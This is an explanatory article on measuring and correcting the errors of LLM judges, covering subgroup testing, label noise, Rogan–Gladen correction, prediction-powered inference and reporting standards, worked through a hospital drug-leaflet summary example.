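When groups of people disagree on a question, averaging their labels can hide which group the judge agrees with. Omar and colleagues examined this using conversational safety labels from people in 13 overlapping groups, defined by age, education, gender and race. Four judges passed the test on everyone's labels together, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters. Testing each group separately requires at least three labels per item from each group, which may be more than a small team can collect. It is also unnecessary for factual questions, such as whether a dose is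 wrong.

### Account for errors in the human labels

A common objection is that human labels are too unreliable to serve as a standard. Random errors in them do make a judge look worse than it is, especially on the rarer class. Suppose 200 of 1,000 summaries are bad, and a single pharmacist randomly mislabels 5% of the good summaries and 5% of the bad ones. The pharmacist then labels 230 summaries as bad, but only 190 of them are. A perfect judge would reject only 190 of those 230, so its measured specificity would be 0.83 instead of 1.

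If three pharmacists make such errors independently, their majority vote is wrong on only 0.7% of summaries, and the perfect judge's measured specificity rises to 0.97. Adding raters therefore solves much of the problem, but it does not help when all the pharmacists make the same mistake, for example because they rely on an outdated guideline. In that case, a reference answer or an expert from outside the group can help.

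*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes assessing judges without human labels. Its method, Sage, has a judge compare six answers to each of 650 questions, taking all 15 pairs in both orders. Sage measures the share of pairs on which the verdict changes with the order, and the number of verdicts that would have to change for the judge's preferences to fit a single ranking. If a judge prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, its preferences are inconsistent, and we can detect this without knowing which answer is best.

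Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases, in which one model had written all six answers. People were no better, giving inconsistent verdicts on about 33% of pairs in complex tasks. This inconsistency is a problem for studies that compare very similar texts, but it is weaker evidence about whether pharmacists can recognise a missing warning.

A judge that always chose the longer answer would get the best possible score on both measures, however often it was wrong. To show that Sage predicts accuracy, Feng and colleagues compared its results for 13 models with two benchmarks that have established correct answers, and found correlations of 0.79 to 0.89. At least one of those benchmarks relies on human labels, so the evidence for Sage depends partly on the kind of labels it is meant to replace. The correlations also describe general differences between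 models, so they cannot show whether a particular judge is accurate on medical leaflets.

Sage is still useful for discarding inconsistent judges before anyone starts labelling. Feng and colleagues found that having judges write their own rubric first reduced order-related inconsistency by 16.1%, and a team can also measure this improvement without labels. The team then needs to test the remaining judges against human labels.

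### Test again when something changes

The hospital group keeps its 450 labelled summaries and reruns the judge on them whenever the model or the prompt changes, which requires no new human work. If the new verdicts differ from the old ones more often than identical runs of the old version differ from each other, the group recalculates the error rates for each source. It should not use the same summaries to choose among many new prompts, because repeated selection would gradually fit the prompt to those summaries.

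New kinds of text require new labels. If the summariser starts writing in bullet points, or the hospital adds leaflets for cancer drugs, the old summaries cannot show how the judge handles the new ones. The same applies when the comparison includes a new system.

Netflix checks for such changes continuously. According to FORSMILE, people regrade about 300 outputs a week, and Netflix retunes the judge if it has drifted from their verdicts. People also approve every change to the rubric, and the company can quickly restore the previous version. Netflix has not published figures on how much its recommendation explanations affect viewing, so the account does not show how well this practice works.

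If 10% of the outputs are bad, a weekly sample of 300 contains about 30 bad ones, so the margin of error for a specificity of 0.80 is about 0.14 either way. The company would quickly notice a collapse in the judge's performance, but it would need to combine several weeks of results to detect a fall from 0.80 to 0.70.

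## Correcting a judge's scores and reporting their uncertainty

The labels that the hospital group collected to test its judge also show how far the judge's scores are off and in which direction, so the group can correct its results for the thousands of summaries that nobody labelled. Items with both human labels and judge verdicts form a calibration set. A corrected score also needs an interval, because a small calibration set gives only a rough estimate of the judge's errors.

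### From the reported pass rate to the true one

With θ for a system's true pass rate and p for the rate that the judge reports, the formula given earlier is

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives p = (1 − specificity) + J × θ, where J is Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1). Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / J

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for estimating how common a disease is when the screening test is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges.

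For example, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 has a J of 0.6. A system with a true pass rate of 40% gets a reported rate of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 54%, and a system with a true rate of 50% gets 60%, so the real gap of 10 points shrinks to 6. The correction recovers the true rates, since (0.54 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 40% and (0.60 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 50%.

This judge overstates every pass rate below 75% and understates every rate above it. At exactly 75%, the bad answers it accepts (0.25 × 0.3) balance the good ones it rejects (0.75 × 0.1).

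The formula can also give impossible results. If the same judge accepted only 25% of a system's answers, the corrected rate would be −8%. Lee and colleagues set such values to 0, but a clearly negative estimate probably means that the error rates do not apply to these answers, because a judge that accepts 30% of bad answers should accept at least about 30% of any large set.

### When a judge saves labels

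The correction uses three estimates, each with its own sampling error: the reported rate p from n judged answers, the specificity from m₀ bad answers with human labels, and the sensitivity from m₁ good ones. Lee and colleagues combine them in an approximate variance:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J²

The simple 95% interval is the corrected rate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this variance. For small samples, they recommend adding one right and one wrong verdict to the counts behind each error rate.

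Suppose the judge grades 1,000 answers and accepts 54%, and the calibration set contains 100 good and 100 bad answers. The three terms are 0.00025, 0.00076 and 0.00014. Dividing their sum by 0.36 gives a variance of 0.0032, so the interval around 40% is about ±11 points. Having the judge grade more answers would hardly narrow the interval, because even an unlimited number would leave it at ±10 points.

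If the researcher ignored the judge and had people label 200 random answers, the interval would be about ±7 points. Using the judge's 1,000 verdicts has therefore made the result less precise. The comparison slightly favors the judge, because at a pass rate of 40%, people would have to label about 250 random answers to find 100 good ones.

A more accurate judge reverses this result. The table assumes 200 random human labels, an unlimited number of judged answers, and a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity. Human labels alone would give an uncertainty of ±6.8 points at a true pass rate of 40%.

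| Sensitivity and specificity | 95% interval at a true rate of 40% | True rates at which the judge beats human labels alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | ±9.2 points | none |
| 0.85 | ±7.1 points | none |
| 0.90 | ±5.2 points | 17% to 83% |
| 0.95 | ±3.4 points | 6% to 94% |

Lee and colleagues tested seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, against Chatbot Arena users' votes on comparisons with Alpaca-13B, a chatbot from 2023. None was accurate enough for this method to beat using human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another set of human preferences.

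The correction can also make a correct ranking wrong. Lee and colleagues ranked six chatbots by their win rates, using 10% of the human votes for calibration, and repeated this with 100 random splits of the data. Gemini 3 Flash's raw verdicts never reproduced the voters' full ranking, while its corrected verdicts did in 37% of splits. GPT-4.1's raw verdicts reproduced it in 86% of splits and its corrected verdicts in 46%. When 40% of the votes were used for calibration, GPT-4.1's corrected verdicts reproduced the ranking in 75% of splits and its raw verdicts in 61%. The correction removes bias but adds noise, so it helps only if the bias was a larger problem than the added noise.

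### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses human labels only to measure the judge and ignores what they show about the system. If the labelled answers are a random sample of the system's output, the share that people accept is itself an estimate of the true pass rate. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) makes use of this. It measures by how much the judge overstates the pass rate on the labelled answers, then subtracts that amount from the judge's pass rate on the rest:

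PPI estimate = judge's rate on unlabelled answers − (judge's rate on labelled answers − human rate on labelled answers)

If people accept 42% of 200 labelled answers and the judge accepts 55% of them, the judge overstates the rate by 13 percentage points. If it accepts 54% of the 1,000 unlabelled answers, subtracting those 13 points gives an estimate of 41%.

The same formula works for average scores on a scale of 1 to 5. The Rogan–Gladen correction is harder to extend because the researcher needs to know how often the judge mistakes each grade for each of the others. With six grades, the researcher has to estimate 30 error rates instead of two.

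A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight, λ (lambda), that controls how much the judge's verdicts count:

PPI++ estimate = human rate on labelled answers + λ × (judge's rate on unlabelled answers − judge's rate on labelled answers)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it is the human labels alone. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the value that makes the interval narrowest for accept-or-reject verdicts, with n unlabelled and m labelled answers:

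λ = n/(n + m) × θ(1 − θ)J / [p(1 − p)]

In the example λ is about 0.5, so the estimate is 42% + 0.5 × (54% − 55%) = 41.5%. A poor judge does little harm to the estimate. If the judge only guesses, J is 0, so λ is also 0 and the estimate uses only the human labels.

The next table applies Chen and colleagues' variance formulas, and the variance formula for the Rogan–Gladen correction, to the earlier judge (sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.7). It assumes a true pass rate of 40%, human labels for 200 randomly chosen answers, and 1,000 other answers that only the judge has graded.

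| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±10.6 points |
| PPI | ±6.9 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.7 points |

Getting to ±5.7 points with human labels alone would take about 280 labels, about 80 more than with this judge. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples PPI is always more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect, and that no other standard method beats PPI++ on accept-or-reject verdicts. Both results assume that the labelled answers are a random sample.

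They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes for Claude Opus 4 against three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and 10% of the votes as labels. In several cases, none of the uncorrected 90% intervals from 1,000 random splits contained the true win rate. The PPI++ intervals contained it about as often as they should and were 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 76 to 96 points for the Rogan–Gladen correction.

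However, each comparison had fewer than 50 labels, and 49 human labels alone would give a 90% interval about 24 points wide. Using the judges therefore did not reduce the number of human labels needed here. This is expected, because their J was only 0.14 to 0.46 and the researcher also has to estimate λ from the same few labels.

A judge's verdicts can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the labels. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) takes this limit from earlier work. In its example, ρ is 0.59 and the limit is 1.5. Doubling the effective number of labels requires a correlation of at least 0.71.

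### Unequal errors between systems

If a judge has the same error rates on two systems, its errors only shrink the measured gap between them, but if the rates differ, the errors can create a gap between equally good systems or make the worse system score higher.

Suppose systems A and B both have a true pass rate of 50%, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.9 for both. Its specificity is 0.5 for A and 0.8 for B, perhaps because A's style makes its mistakes harder to spot, or because self-preference biases the judge toward A's output. The judge then passes 70% of A's outputs (0.45 + 0.25) and 55% of B's (0.45 + 0.10).

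| Error rates used in the correction | System A | System B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw scores) | 70% | 55% | 15 points |
| Each system's own | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| B's for both | 71% | 50% | 21 points |
| A's for both | 50% | 13% | 38 points |
| The average of the two | 64% | 36% | 27 points |

Only using separate error rates for each system removes the false gap. Using the same rates for both divides the raw gap by J, which always widens the gap and never changes which system is ahead. A shared correction therefore doesn't help a researcher who only wants to know which system is better.

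Li found a real case of a judge reversing the ranking of two models on τ-bench, a test in which AI agents handle customer service requests. An agent succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. By this measure, GPT-4o scored 9 points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the retail tasks, but the judge, GPT-6 Sol, rated GPT-4o 17.8 points higher (95% interval 11.8 to 24.1).

The agents' instructions forbade them to use a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, and GPT-4o broke it far less often. GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in 32% of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations and in none of its rejections of GPT-4o's. The database check doesn't test for the rule, so some of the judge's apparent errors come from a stricter definition of success. The researcher has to define success before correcting the scores, because a correction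 would replace the judge's definition with the database check's.

### Error rates borrowed from another system

Measuring the judge's error rates for every system requires a new set of labels for each one. Measuring them once and reusing them would avoid this, and a result from Lee and colleagues seems to support doing so. They show that the Rogan–Gladen correction stays accurate when the share of good answers changes between the calibration set and the new data, while PPI does not.

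For example, suppose 70% of the answers in an old calibration set are good, but only 50% of the new answers are. The earlier judge accepts 72% of the old answers and 60% of the new ones. PPI subtracts the 2-point overstatement in the old set and gives 58%. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives (0.60 − 0.3) / 0.6, which is the correct 50%. For the same reason, a researcher who adds extra bad answers to a calibration set can still use the Rogan–Gladen correction, but must weight the labels before using PPI.

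This robustness depends on the assumption that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the calibration set and in the new data. Lee and colleagues justify it by pointing out that researchers normally use the same judge and prompt for both. But the error rates also depend on the answers being judged. If a new system makes subtler mistakes, specificity falls even though the judge is the same. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length, style or the type of prompt could break the assumption, and suggest correcting short and long answers separately.

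*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested what happens when a judge's error rates differ between the model they were measured on and the model they are applied to. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with an answer key. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Fiedler measured the judges' error rates on Qwen's answers to a third of the questions and applied those rates to both models, as a developer might when comparing a new model with an old one.

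The table shows Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. The column for separate error rates is based on twice as many labels as the column on either side.

| Subject and judge | True gap | Raw verdicts | Qwen's error rates for both | Separate error rates | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |
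| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −0.8 (−8.6 to +7.2) | −0.8 (−8.3 to +6.0) |

In biology, Gemma 3 was more accurate than Qwen, but the raw verdicts put Qwen ahead, and correcting them with borrowed error rates widened that lead considerably. The judge, Mistral Large, accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. Its J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma 3, which is close to guessing. Some of the rejections may have been reasonable, because the judge assessed the reasoning while the answer key checks only the final choice, but the verdicts still rank the two models' accuracy in the wrong order.

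Using separate error rates removed the confident wrong answer in biology, but J was so small that dividing by it made the intervals too wide to be useful. PPI++ put the right model ahead but overstated its lead. It used the same labelled questions to produce its estimates for both judges, so an unlucky sample may explain the overstatement.

The mathematics results are a warning against relying on a significance test to justify borrowing. The difference in J between the two models was not statistically significant for either judge, yet the borrowed rates turned a near-tie into a significant lead for Qwen. Fiedler derives the error that borrowing adds to a system's estimated pass rate:

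error = [θ × (own sensitivity − borrowed sensitivity) − (1 − θ) × (own specificity − borrowed specificity)] / borrowed J

For Mistral Large in mathematics, this gives −5.4 points, most of the 7-point error in Gemma 3's estimated accuracy.

Fiedler recommends reporting the difference in J between systems as a check. This is useful, but it can miss unequal treatment, because a judge can have the same J on two systems while its sensitivity and specificity differ. For example, J is 0.5 for both systems if the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6 on one, and 0.7 and 0.8 on the other. If both systems had a true pass rate of 50%, the first would score 65% and the second 45%.

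Something similar happened on Fiedler's engineering questions with Mistral Large. J did not differ significantly between Gemma 3 and Qwen, but specificity clearly did (0.64 for Gemma 3 and 0.80 for Qwen). Borrowed error rates turned Gemma 3's true lead of 1.2 points into one of 20.8 points. It is therefore safer to compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

Li's study of coding agents suggests that borrowing error rates is especially risky when a system improves. Three judges, including GPT-6 Sol, assessed fixes from 20 pairs of old and new versions on SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real software faults and automatic tests decide whether each fix works. Correcting the new version's score with the judge's error rates on the old version made the comparison between versions less accurate than using the raw verdicts in 59 of 60 cases, and the average error rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

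Some of this increase arose because these judges had a low J (0.19 to 0.38), and dividing by a low J magnifies noise. In simulations where the judges treated every agent alike on a given task, the correction still multiplied the error by 1.7 on average, compared with about 5 in the real data. The judges also accepted failed fixes more often when they came from stronger agents, even on the same tasks. If a new version of an agent is stronger than the old one, the old version's error rates would understate how many of the new version's failures the judge accepts.

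The automatic tests are imperfect. GPT-5.5 was given the official fix and the tests, but not the test results, and it disagreed with the tests on 23% of the failed fixes that most judges had accepted. It did not disagree more often on fixes from stronger agents, so test errors probably do not explain the pattern.

### Labelling both systems

To check whether a judge's error rates for one system also apply to another, a researcher has to label answers from both, so reusing the rates saves much less labeling. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) estimates that detecting a 10-point difference in one error rate takes about 292 answers of the relevant kind from each system. With that many labels, the researcher can often compare the systems directly.

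Crayton's own data show the difference in precision. Six models answered questions about invented films, cities and scientists, then received follow-up prompts that put different amounts of pressure on them. An automatic scorer that combined rules with an LLM judge flagged replies that made unsupported claims. Its overall F1 score was 0.916, but the share of sound replies it flagged ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across the six prompts. With only 48 replies per prompt, some of this variation may be due to chance.

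The scorer's results for one pair of prompts differed by 11.3 points. Correcting each prompt's score with its own error rates gave an estimated gap of 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. Labelling the same 300 cases under both prompts gave an estimate of 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8. The labels came from another language model, Mistral Large 3, so the figures show each method's precision, not how well the scorer agrees with people.

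Even PPI++ may add little precision to a direct comparison of two similar systems. With 80 tasks labelled for both versions of a coding agent, Li's intervals averaged 14.9 points wide without the judges and 14.2 with them. Two versions of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the comparison depends on the few tasks where they differ, and the judges' verdicts provided little information about those.

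The hospital group has a better judge. The calibration set contains 150 random summaries from each system, and the pharmacists accepted 73% of the old system's summaries and 80% of the new one's. Suppose the judge then grades another 2,000 summaries from each system and accepts 75% of the old system's and 83% of the new one's. The raw gap is 8 points. If the group ignores the judge's errors, the interval is 5.5 to 10.5 points, all of which would be above the hospital's threshold of 5.

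PPI++, applied to each system separately, gives 74.1% and 79.3%. The gap is now 5.2 points, with an interval from about −1 to 11.5 if the two results are independent. Using the judge reduces the margin on the gap to ±6.3 points, from ±9.5 with the pharmacists' labels alone. But the group cannot yet conclude that the new system is better, and it needs more labels before the hospital decides.

### What a paper should report

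Fiedler and Crayton each list what to report, and their lists largely agree. The table combines their main points with the details needed to repeat the judging, and applies them to the hospital's study.

| What to report | In the hospital's study |
|---|---|
| Judge | Dated model version, full prompt, settings and number of runs per summary |
| Quantity of interest | Difference between the two systems' shares of acceptable summaries |
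| Calibration design | 150 random summaries per system from the same leaflets, none used to tune the prompt; three pharmacists who did not see the source or the verdict |
| Error rates for each system | Old: sensitivity 0.95, specificity 0.85 (interval 0.71 to 0.93). New: sensitivity 0.98, specificity 0.70 (0.52 to 0.83) |
| Raw result | 75% and 83% on 2,000 further summaries each |
| Estimator | PPI++, with each system's own labels |
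| Corrected result | 5.2 points, 95% interval −1 to 11.5 |
| What the interval covers | Chance in which summaries the group sampled, but not errors in the pharmacists' labels or later changes to the judge |

The raw result belongs in the paper so that readers can see how much the correction changed it. Crayton also recommends publishing the counts of right and wrong verdicts for each condition, which take up one line per system and let readers redo the correction with another method.

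The group should choose its estimator before it sees the results. In Fiedler's biology test, five methods gave estimates from −33 to +15 points with the same judge, so a researcher who chose a method afterwards could have supported either model. If J is low or the error rates differ widely between systems, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for the method with the most favourable result.
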